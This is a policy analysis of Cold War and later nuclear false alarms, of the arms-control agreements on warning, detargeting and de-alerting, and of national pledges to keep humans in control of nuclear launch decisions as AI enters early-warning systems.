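Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), puts the start of the main alarm at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the number shown rose from two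 to 200, and within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. A few minutes later the screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen then showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States.

NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false attack. NORAD's officers could therefore say with some confidence that no attack was under way, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

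Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine. However, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, said that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

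Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the night from declassified records and found the human part of the system less impressive than Senators Hart and Goldwater did. From the start, the officers had sensor data showing no attack, and NORAD declared "all clear" within about three minutes. Yet 24 minutes into the 33-minute alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer raised it to a higher level of conference. The senators say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedures, the change also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

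NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines again, although by then everyone knew that the system was producing errors. Brown worried that officers who had seen several false alarms might ignore a real warning.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers took a screen of random numbers seriously because their checklists told them to. He asks what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD would not have settled the matter if NORAD, like the officers, did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

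One of the most famous stories about these alarms may describe either the one in November 1979 or the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m. by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates them to 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November.

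### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

The Soviet warning satellites had been in regular service for only nine months when they reported an American attack on the night of 26 September 1983. One satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a missile launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections failed, according to RFE/RL. The computer reported one launch and then four more. In an account quoted in Intel Today's *Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War* (2025), the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, remembered sitting for a few seconds in front of a red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it.

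Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the next command post that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he knew the new system was unreliable. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

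Podvig thinks Petrov made the right call but doubts that it prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed. The computer had apparently sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and there were three more command posts between Petrov and a decision. If they had all believed the alarm, the leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which connects the links needed to transmit a launch order but does not launch any missiles. The procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

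Podvig's account conflicts with the missile engineer Viktor Surikov's statement that the basic Soviet posture was to strike pre-emptively. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to launch a first strike against American strategic forces. If Surikov was right, it would have been much more dangerous than Podvig allows for the General Staff to believe an alarm. But Podvig's account fits the design of Perimeter, which also waited for explosions.

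The protection may be weaker today. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to leave opponents uncertain and that the underlying procedures have changed little.

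He also suggests that the poor quality of Soviet equipment made the country safer in one respect, because operators expected it to fail. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. A warning AI that had been right for years would produce fewer false alarms, but its operators would also be less ready to doubt a false alarm when one occurred.

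### January 1995: a rocket from Norway

The 1995 alarm differed from the other three because the radar detected a real rocket. On 25 January, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII toward the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile, with a height and range close to those of the American Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

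Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar crew. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the site before, so a crew used to smaller ones might not have recognised it. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his military leaders. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) questions that judgment. Podvig doubts the briefcase story. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The public record does not show who ruled out an attack,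 or on what evidence.

### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Petrov's doubt about a surprise attack was sensible and statistically sound, because the probability that an alarm is real depends both on how accurate the sensor is and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that in quiet times the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean roughly a 1 per cent chance of attack.

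If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 100 a day during a crisis, 10,000 such days would again bring 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about ten false ones. An alarm would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensor's accuracy had not changed.

If a second sensor of the same quality had errors independent of the first one's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. The table shows the chance of attack in each case. The last row assumes that one AI system combines both feeds and that, once in 10,000 days, an error in the AI makes both sensors appear to report an attack.

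| What the leader learns | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors report an attack | 91% | 99.99% |
| One sensor reports an attack and the other sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Both appear to report an attack, through one AI system | 9% | 99% |

In quiet times, the shared AI lowers the probability that a double alarm signals a real attack from 91 per cent to 9 per cent, even though it fails only a tenth as often as either sensor. Its errors are still a hundred times more common than simultaneous false alarms from two independent sensors, so they cause almost all the false double alarms. If the AI failed as often as a single sensor, the second sensor would add almost nothing.

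The third row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when working sensors exposed the error by detecting nothing. In the crisis column, the lack of any detection by these sensors reduces the chance of attack from 91 to 9 per cent. Leaders would lose this check if they saw only the AI's combined assessment. Combining the data could still be worthwhile, since a good program may filter out many errors that a single sensor would make. But the officers would also need to see each sensor's data separately, without it passing through the AI.

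Real warning systems raise low-level alarms far more often than the sensor in the example. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or one every four days, and none of the threats turned out to be an attack. Four conferences went to the next level, including those of November and June. Of the other two, one concerned a falling rocket body and the other a Soviet training launch. The senators also recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. A system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose would remove that separation, because it would both assess the attack and select the response.

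The two columns also show how a forecast can make a false alarm more dangerous. If a model like the KGB's wrongly persuaded leaders that the daily chance of attack had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, they would be 91 per cent sure that an alarm was real when they should be only 1 per cent sure.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other

A government that receives a doubtful missile warning may want to ask the other side what is happening. It may also want advance notice of tests and exercises that could look like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made six main arrangements for these purposes, beginning in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Russia later took over the Soviet commitments.

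| Arrangement | What it promised | Error it addresses | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between the two governments for emergencies | Leaders cannot reach each other quickly | In place, with newer technology |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of certain nuclear accidents and unexplained warnings | One side mistakes an accident for an attack | In force |
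| Prevention of nuclear war agreement, 1973 | Urgent consultations if there is a risk of nuclear conflict | A wider crisis turns into a nuclear one | In force |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | A permanently staffed office in each capital to exchange notices | Routine notices arrive late or go astray | In force |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | One side mistakes a test for an attack | In force |
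| Joint warning centre, 1998–2000 | American and Russian officers sharing warning data in Moscow | One side cannot check its own false alarm | Never opened |

The agreements of 1971, 1973, 1987 and 1988 have no expiry date, and neither government appears to have withdrawn from any of them. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, its foreign ministry said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

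The hotline began as a teletype link, not the red telephone shown in films, because written messages give translators time and are harder to misunderstand than speech. A leader can use it to ask a question, but one who already suspects an attack has little reason to believe a reassuring answer. In *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023) found that every former official and expert they consulted worried about whether policymakers could make the intent behind nuclear decisions clear.

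The 1971 agreement comes closest to dealing with false alarms. Each side must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also report any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. But in the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors detected no objects and nobody interfered with them. The false warnings came from American computers, so Washington could have argued it had nothing to report.

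The two governments had a channel and a legal framework for dealing with false alarms, but they quarrelled over this one. On 14 November 1979, after the story had reached the newspapers, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Nearly three weeks later, a mid-level American official delivered a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, had objected that the draft was gratuitously insulting, according to the National Security Archive. Shulman also wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

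Brezhnev had a practical reason to want an explanation, because Soviet intelligence might have seen the American fighters and the airborne command post take off and not known why. When reporters asked in 1980 whether alerts on the two sides could set each other off, an American official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. A notification rule suited to AI would have to cover both false attacks created inside a computer and the precautions that forces take in response.

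The 1973 agreement is broader. The two countries must consult if relations between them, or between either of them and a third country, appear to involve a risk of nuclear war. But the agreement sets no timetable, and each government judges for itself whether such a risk exists. Consultation may help in a crisis that develops over days, but it offers little help to an officer who has six minutes to judge an alarm.

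The 1988 agreement is the most precise of the six. Each notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land, and the parties send it through the risk reduction centres. The agreement did not cover the 1995 launch, because Norway was not a party and the Black Brant was a scientific rocket. Norway gave notice by letter anyway, but the information seems not to have passed from the Russian officials who received the letter to the radar crew.

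Presidents Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data. In a trial over the New Year of 2000, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado Springs in case the change of date caused computers to report false attacks. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the memorandum for a permanent joint centre in Moscow in June 2000, but the project stalled over taxes and legal liability, and then relations between the two countries worsened.

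This was probably the most useful of the six for a false alarm like those of 1979 to 1983, because it would have provided a second set of sensors. It would also have helped Russia, which needed it more. In 2000, Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's network of warning radars and satellites was breaking down. Headlines in the *Blog archive* of Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggest that part of the problem remains. One from December 2025 describes the satellites as "not in good shape", and another a few days later says they "may not be dead yet".

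Shared data would have been less useful if Russia suspected an American attack, because the Americans might have kept their own missiles off the shared screen. An empty screen therefore could not have ruled out an attack. The centre's data would have been more convincing about launches by third countries, such as Norway's.

Outsiders can check compliance with some of these promises much more easily than with others. A country that launches a long-range missile without notice has to expect the other side's satellites to detect it, but a false alarm inside a command centre may leave no trace outside. On 28 May 1980, the faulty American chip made one screen show an attack of 2,020 missiles and another show 9,000 for about six seconds. The public did not learn of this until the government declassified documents decades later.

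China belongs to none of these arrangements, although Xi Jinping proposed a crisis mechanism in 2026.

### India's accidental missile launch in 2022

India and Pakistan have similar safeguards but much less time to use them, because a missile can cross their border within minutes. One hotline links their military operations chiefs, and another links senior officials in their foreign ministries. In a 1988 agreement they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999, they agreed to notify each other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement deals with accidents involving nuclear weapons.

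On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that landed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Analysts widely identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident the next day. India did not publicly admit launching the missile until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. India later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

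The agreements had obvious gaps in this case. The rule on missile tests did not apply, because this was not a test and a BrahMos is not a ballistic missile. The 2007 agreement did not apply either, because it covered nuclear weapons and this missile was conventional. The Lahore promise came closer to applying, since Pakistan could not have known during the flight what the missile was carrying. But the promise depended on India judging that its own accident might lead to nuclear war.

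Using the hotlines required no such judgement. India could have used them while the missile was in the air, or at least before Pakistan announced the incident. Pakistan's restraint probably had more to do with the arrival of a single missile at a calm time than with anything India told it. During a military crisis, Pakistani officers would have had much stronger grounds to treat the same missile as the start of an attack.

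## The 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles at each other

The warning agreements gave each side more information about the other's missiles but did not change the missiles. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to change a setting in the missiles' computers so that none would be aimed at a target in peacetime. This is the closest precedent for an agreement about launch software. However, no outsider could check the setting, and the missiles' owner could change it back almost at once. A similar promise about AI would probably have the same two weaknesses.

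### What the governments promised

In the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would "direct the detargeting" of their strategic missiles by 30 May 1994. Their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The declaration was a political commitment, with no provision for inspections.

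The idea seems to have come from Moscow. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, wrote in *Nukes Without Targets* (The Moscow Times) that it arose in a small office there soon after the failed coup of August 1991. A Russian diplomat then argued in a newspaper that switching off the missiles' computer programs would be simpler and cheaper than scrapping the missiles.

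According to the White House (1994), a long-range missile can fly to any of several targets stored in the weapon system's computers, and before the agreement the United States routinely set its missiles on alert to a target from the war plan. The submarine-launched Trident I and Trident II and the land-based Peacekeeper, also called the MX, would now hold no target data. The fourth American type, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so these missiles would point at areas of ocean. Russia told the United States that its own measures were comparable.

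Britain made a similar agreement with Russia a month later. The defence ministry removed the target coordinates from its Polaris submarine missiles, Bellamy reported in *Britain stops pointing its missiles at Russia*. The computer tapes immediately available would have sent the missiles into the deep ocean, but in a crisis the navy could quickly have obtained tapes with real targets. A British minister told Parliament that the agreement would not affect the planned deployment of warheads (Hansard, 1994).

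China and Russia exchanged the same pledge in September 1994 and also promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. In 2001 they put both promises into Article 2 of their friendship treaty (text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements), which made the pledge legally binding, unlike the American and British versions. They extended the treaty for another five years in May 2026, according to *No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026).

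The United States found China harder to persuade. Beijing had insisted that Washington also promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it dropped this condition in June 1998. Clinton said the resulting agreement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. This was wrong, because detargeting changes where a missile lands but does not prevent it from launching. Ten days after the announcement, a Pentagon spokesman said he understood that no details had been worked out, and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The briefing is listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

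In 2000 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China jointly declared that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state. They left the pledge out of their 2010 joint statement but repeated it in the White House's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), published on 3 January. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and soon announced a heightened nuclear alert. It could do both without openly breaking the pledge, because no other country could see where its missiles were aimed.

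### Ten seconds to undo

In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Bruce Blair told Congress in March 1997 that the Russian military had set its missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. With one order over a computer network called Signal-A, the General Staff could re-aim all the silo-based missiles at those targets in ten seconds. American missiles could be re-aimed just as fast, so the agreement had not slowed a deliberate strike by either country.

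US Strategic Command had seen this as an advantage. In an internal assessment quoted in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), it called detargeting "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential" that would have no effect on deterrence or war-fighting.

The agreement provided no way to check any of this. A missile with a target in its computer looks the same from outside as one without. Kozin thought verification was difficult but possible, and mentioned a proposal to put tamper-proof tags on each missile's computer and read them remotely by satellite. But even a perfect tag would only have shown that the missile had no target at the moment of the reading. If re-aiming takes ten seconds, the missile could be re-aimed right after a reading, and an alarm from the tag would arrive at about the same time as the launch.

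Detargeting could still have helped if a missile launched by accident. An American missile would have come down in the ocean. Blair testified that a Russian one would automatically have switched from the zero flight plan to its main wartime target, which might have been Chicago, London or Beijing. Russian accounts differ. Kozin wrote that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles, which suggests they would have had no target to return to. The defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer, in The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, thought that Russian missiles received their targets along with the launch signal anyway, so Russia had very little to detarget. Blair's account is the most detailed, but it relies on his own research, and there were no inspections to settle the matter.

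An unauthorised launch is a different problem, because someone able to launch a missile might also be able to give it a target. Blair warned that this was true of American missiles too.

Supporters of the agreement valued it mainly as a sign that relations had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* reports that they also argued it had some military value in the unlikely event of an accident. Felgenhauer agreed that it made an accidental war less likely, but urged politicians to take up harder problems "instead of coming up with new symbolic acts of good will". Blair was harsher, saying the two presidents had given the public the impression that the missiles were no longer an immediate threat, when their steps were "entirely cosmetic and symbolic".

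Blair's judgement seems right for most of the ways a machine could start a nuclear war. A computer with launch authority would send the targets with its order, as would a president deceived by a false warning. The ocean setting protects only against a missile that launches without any such order. This benefit is real but small, and it depends entirely on what the missile does by default when something goes wrong. If Blair was right about the Russian default, the two countries got different amounts of safety from the same promise.

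### De-alerting: delay that an order cannot remove

De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes so that a weapon takes longer to launch. Blair argued for it in a 1995 book, and Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel made the best-known case for it in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). They calculated that the United States and Russia could still fire more than 5,000 nuclear weapons at each other within half an hour.

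Blair and colleagues thought the danger was greatest in Russia, where warning radars were failing and most of the forces designed to survive an attack were at their bases. Only two of Russia's 26 missile submarines were usually on patrol, and nearly all its truck-mounted missiles were parked in garages. The General Staff apparently feared that an American first strike would leave Russia with only tens of missiles, so it planned to launch on warning. Blair and colleagues therefore wanted the United States to take the first step by storing the warheads best able to destroy Russian silos and command posts. Russia would then have less reason to keep its own missiles ready to launch.

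There was a precedent in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. This took only a few days. A week later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated.

Most of the proposed methods were mechanical. Maintenance crews could pin open the switch that allows a missile's engine to ignite, and someone would have to enter each silo to remove the pin. Russian experts were considering other methods because Russia lacked storage for large numbers of warheads. Russia could disable the mechanism that opens a silo's lid, so that raising the lid would take a large crane. It could also replace a missile's nose cone with a flat cover that sheltered the warheads but made flight impossible. Truck-mounted missiles fire through a sliding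 garage roof, so Russia could alter the garage.

Blair's later paper, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, describes further options and estimates how long each would take to reverse. The table combines these estimates with the earlier ones.

| Measure | What reverses it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| No target in the missile's computer | An order over the command network | Seconds to minutes |
| American submarine on "modified alert" | The crew prepares the launch tubes | About 18 hours |
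| Safety switches set in every Minuteman silo | Crews visit the silos one by one | About a day for most of the force |
| Warheads stored in silos or launch tubes next to their missiles | Crews refit each warhead | Days to weeks |
| Warheads in central depots | Crews move the warheads and refit them | Weeks to months |

### Would countries race to re-alert?

The main objection is that a launch delay could make a crisis more dangerous, even if it makes peacetime safer. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that missiles unable to launch are inviting targets. In a crisis, each side would worry that the other could ready its forces sooner. If one side began re-alerting, the other could not tell whether it planned to attack, and whichever side was ahead would be tempted to strike before it lost its lead.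 A government that saw this danger might decide not to re-alert, which would leave its missiles exposed for longer.

Schelling's model suggests that the objection depends on how much a surprise attack would gain. A side should hold back as long as *P*, the chance of being attacked, is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a surprise attack. De-alerting should lower *P* in ordinary times by making a mistaken launch less likely, but during a race to re-alert, both *P* and *h* could rise. If catching the opponent's missiles without their warheads raised *h* to 0.9, the limit for *P* would be 10 per cent, and a leader watching the other side refit its warheads could easily believe that the chance of attack was higher than that. If the victim would still have enough submarines at sea to retaliate, a surprise attack would gain much less, and an *h* of 0.2, for example, would put the limit at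 80 per cent.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much would survive an attack. Blair and colleagues calculated that their plan would leave six American submarines at sea with up to 576 warheads. Russia would have between 128 and 400 warheads on two submarines and a few more on hidden trucks. Each side would also have several hundred silos that an attacker would have to destroy. Bailey and Barish were less confident about the submarines, because an attack might cut them off from the leaders who had to give the order to fire.

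Kristensen and McKinzie call the argument about a re-alerting race a "straw man". The United States and Russia already plan to send more submarines to sea, disperse bombers and load extra warheads in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Any danger from a race therefore applies to the present forces as well as to de-alerted ones. They also point out that earlier reductions in readiness caused no instability. NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe went from being ready within minutes to being ready within weeks in 1995, and within months in 2002.

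The first reply is strong, but it shows only that alert forces have the same problem, not that de-alerted forces would have less of it. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because those reductions came when relations were good and left thousands of warheads on alert, so no country ever depended on winning a race to restore its forces. Many of the missiles taken off alert in 1991 were also due to be destroyed, so they would never have returned to service. Bailey and Barish made the same complaint about the 1997 plan, which they considered to be largely early disarmament.

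Blair's later paper answers the objection better by changing the design. He concedes that putting all the warheads in a few depots would be risky, because an enemy with a handful of hidden weapons could destroy them. He would not complete that step without exact counts of warheads and the participation of the other nuclear powers. Until then, a country could spread the warheads out. In his example, 225 Minuteman missiles stay in their silos without warheads, which are stored in 225 neighbouring silos. Submarines would carry missiles and warheads in separate tubes. An attacker would face as many targets as before, and neither side could gain much by being the first to finish rearming.

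Governments have not been persuaded to take missiles off alert. The Pentagon told Congress in 1999 that the measures it could verify, such as removing warheads, would also be the most destabilising in a crisis. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected lower alert rates for the same reason and kept missiles aimed at the ocean. In 2015 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed that the United States and Russia take 20 per cent of their nuclear forces off alert within a year, as Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* describes. More recent critics also cite China's nuclear build-up and Russian aggression as reasons for staying on alert, as in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*.

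### What a delay does to a faulty machine

A pin in a silo keeps the missile's engine from igniting, whatever caused the launch order. If software with launch authority sent a valid order by mistake, the codes would match and the crews would turn their keys, but the missile would not launch. The pin would work even if nobody had found the fault in the software or knew that a machine had sent the order. The detargeting agreement offers no such protection, because a computer connected to the command network could restore the targets and order the launch over that network. Blair testified that the Russian General Staff could already fire land-based missiles remotely from its war rooms, without the crews.

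A launch delay works only if the machine can't change it. If the timer were part of the launch software, the software or someone who had broken into it could change the delay. The safety switch that Blair recommends for Minuteman silos electronically isolates the missile from outside launch signals, and a person has to go to the silo to reset it.

Even a short delay also protects against false warnings. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the alarm of June 1980 lasted 33 minutes. If a president could not launch for several hours, by then either the warheads would have exploded or the warning would have proved false. A few hours is therefore enough against a false alarm, although Bailey and Barish complained that crews could reverse safety switches and similar devices within hours. If the warning were true, however, the country could not launch its missiles before the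 warheads hit their silos, and it would have to retaliate with whatever survived.

A false forecast is harder to deal with. The KGB's computer model produced gloomy scores for years, and a government that believed such a model would have ample time to remove the pins before it attacked. The delay would still help somewhat, because removing them could take a day or more, giving officials time to question the forecast. But the other side might see the crews at work and conclude that its own fears were justified.

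Outsiders can also check some physical changes without reading any code. Satellites could observe crews removing warheads from silos, and inspectors could confirm that the missiles were empty. Switch positions are much harder to verify. Bailey and Barish thought it would be virtually impossible even with constant surveillance, while Blair claimed only a "modest degree" of verification. This difficulty matters if one country will de-alert only when the other does, but it matters less for protection against a country's own mistakes, because an American missile with its switch pinned open cannot launch on a false American alarm, whether or not Moscow believes the switch is pinned.

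### The difficulty with submarines

A submarine at sea is useful because nobody can find it, which also means nobody can inspect it. If it had to return to port for its warheads, an enemy could destroy it there, so any delay in launching has to depend on equipment and people on board.

In 1997 about half the American submarines at sea were travelling to their launch stations on modified alert. Their crews needed about 18 hours for tasks such as removing the flood plates from the launch tubes before they could fire. Blair and colleagues wanted most of the fleet to stay in this condition and suggested that crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board. Russian crews could not remove theirs because they cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine. Bailey and Barish objected that the American command system would need a complete redesign, that crews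 who rarely practised going to full alert would make more mistakes, and that other countries could not verify the change.

Submarines have the least need to launch quickly because they are the most likely to survive an attack. Britain, which now relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, announced in its 1998 defence review that the submarine on patrol would normally need days of notice to fire, compared with minutes during the Cold War. Britain decided against storing the warheads ashore, arguing that this would make the force more vulnerable and could push a government into earlier and hastier decisions if the strategic situation worsened.

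## National rules that reserve the launch decision for humans

Most promises to keep AI away from the launch decision are unilateral, as was Britain's decision to lengthen its submarines' notice to fire. Their wording differs enough that one country's pledge may allow a system that another's rules out. Most of the pledges are statements of policy, which a government can change without anyone's consent. The US Congress has considered a legally binding ban but had not passed one by early December 2026. North Korea has passed a law that orders an automatic strike in some circumstances.

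### What each government has promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made similar pledges. The table quotes the key words of these pledges, as collected by the Arms Control Association, and also lists the other two states.

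| State | Source of the wording | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" must have a human in the loop |
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| United States, Britain and France | Joint working paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
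| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 treaty conference (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
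| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| North Korea | Law on nuclear forces, September 2022 | A strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system |
| Israel | No known statement | None |

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a pledge about how it controls them.

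Russia's wording is loose enough that a "decisive role" for humans could probably still allow Perimeter, which a leader has to switch on, though its report adds that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it.

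China's white paper doesn't specify which weapons are "relevant". It says human control is meant to prevent "unauthorized actions". That phrase describes a machine firing without orders better than a strike launched on a false warning, because a leader who believes the warning and orders the strike has authorised it.

China and India also promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A government that kept this promise would never launch a pre-emptive strike, even if a machine recommended one. But the promise would not stop a leader from launching on a false warning, because that leader would believe the other side had already attacked. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning, which would expose it to this mistake.

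Pakistan called human control a principle that it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse", which is not quite a pledge about its own forces. But it also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the broad wording of the American, British and French paper, so Pakistan has accepted a wider principle in writing than India has.

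### "Informing and executing" or "the decision to use"

Wording that covers "informing" and "executing" the president's decision applies to more of the launch process than wording that covers the decision alone. In Bruce Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, "informing" the president takes roughly the first ten minutes, when satellites detect the launch and officers assess the warning. "Executing" begins once the president has decided, and includes sending the order and firing the missiles. India's pledge covers only "decisions", and the joint US–China statement of 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

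Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports to a leader that an attack is almost certainly under way. A pledge that covers only the decision allows this as long as the leader gives the order. If the pledge also covers informing the leader, it matters whether people took part in the assessment. The same distinction applies to a program that predicts an attack or recommends a response. A pledge about the decision alone might also let a machine choose the targets and timing once a leader had decided to strike.

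Lin thinks that even the American pledge does not go far enough. He imagines a fully automated chain that turns sensor data into a confident recommendation to the national leader, who has no other information to go on. He thinks this would technically meet the requirement for a human in the loop. That seems doubtful, because the United States could hardly claim to have kept a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president if no person had helped assess the warning. But Lin is right that the scope of the pledges is unclear. No government has explained whether the loop includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets, and the United States decides for itself which actions are "critical".

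The 2026 American report drops the words "all actions critical to" from the 2022 wording. The government can no longer exempt a step by calling it minor rather than "critical", but without "all actions", having one officer read the machine's conclusion aloud might be enough to satisfy the rule. The drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence. An American envoy in Geneva had repeated the full 2022 wording in October 2025, according to the online encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

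The United States also put the broad wording into the first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023. The version that other countries joined that November left it out.

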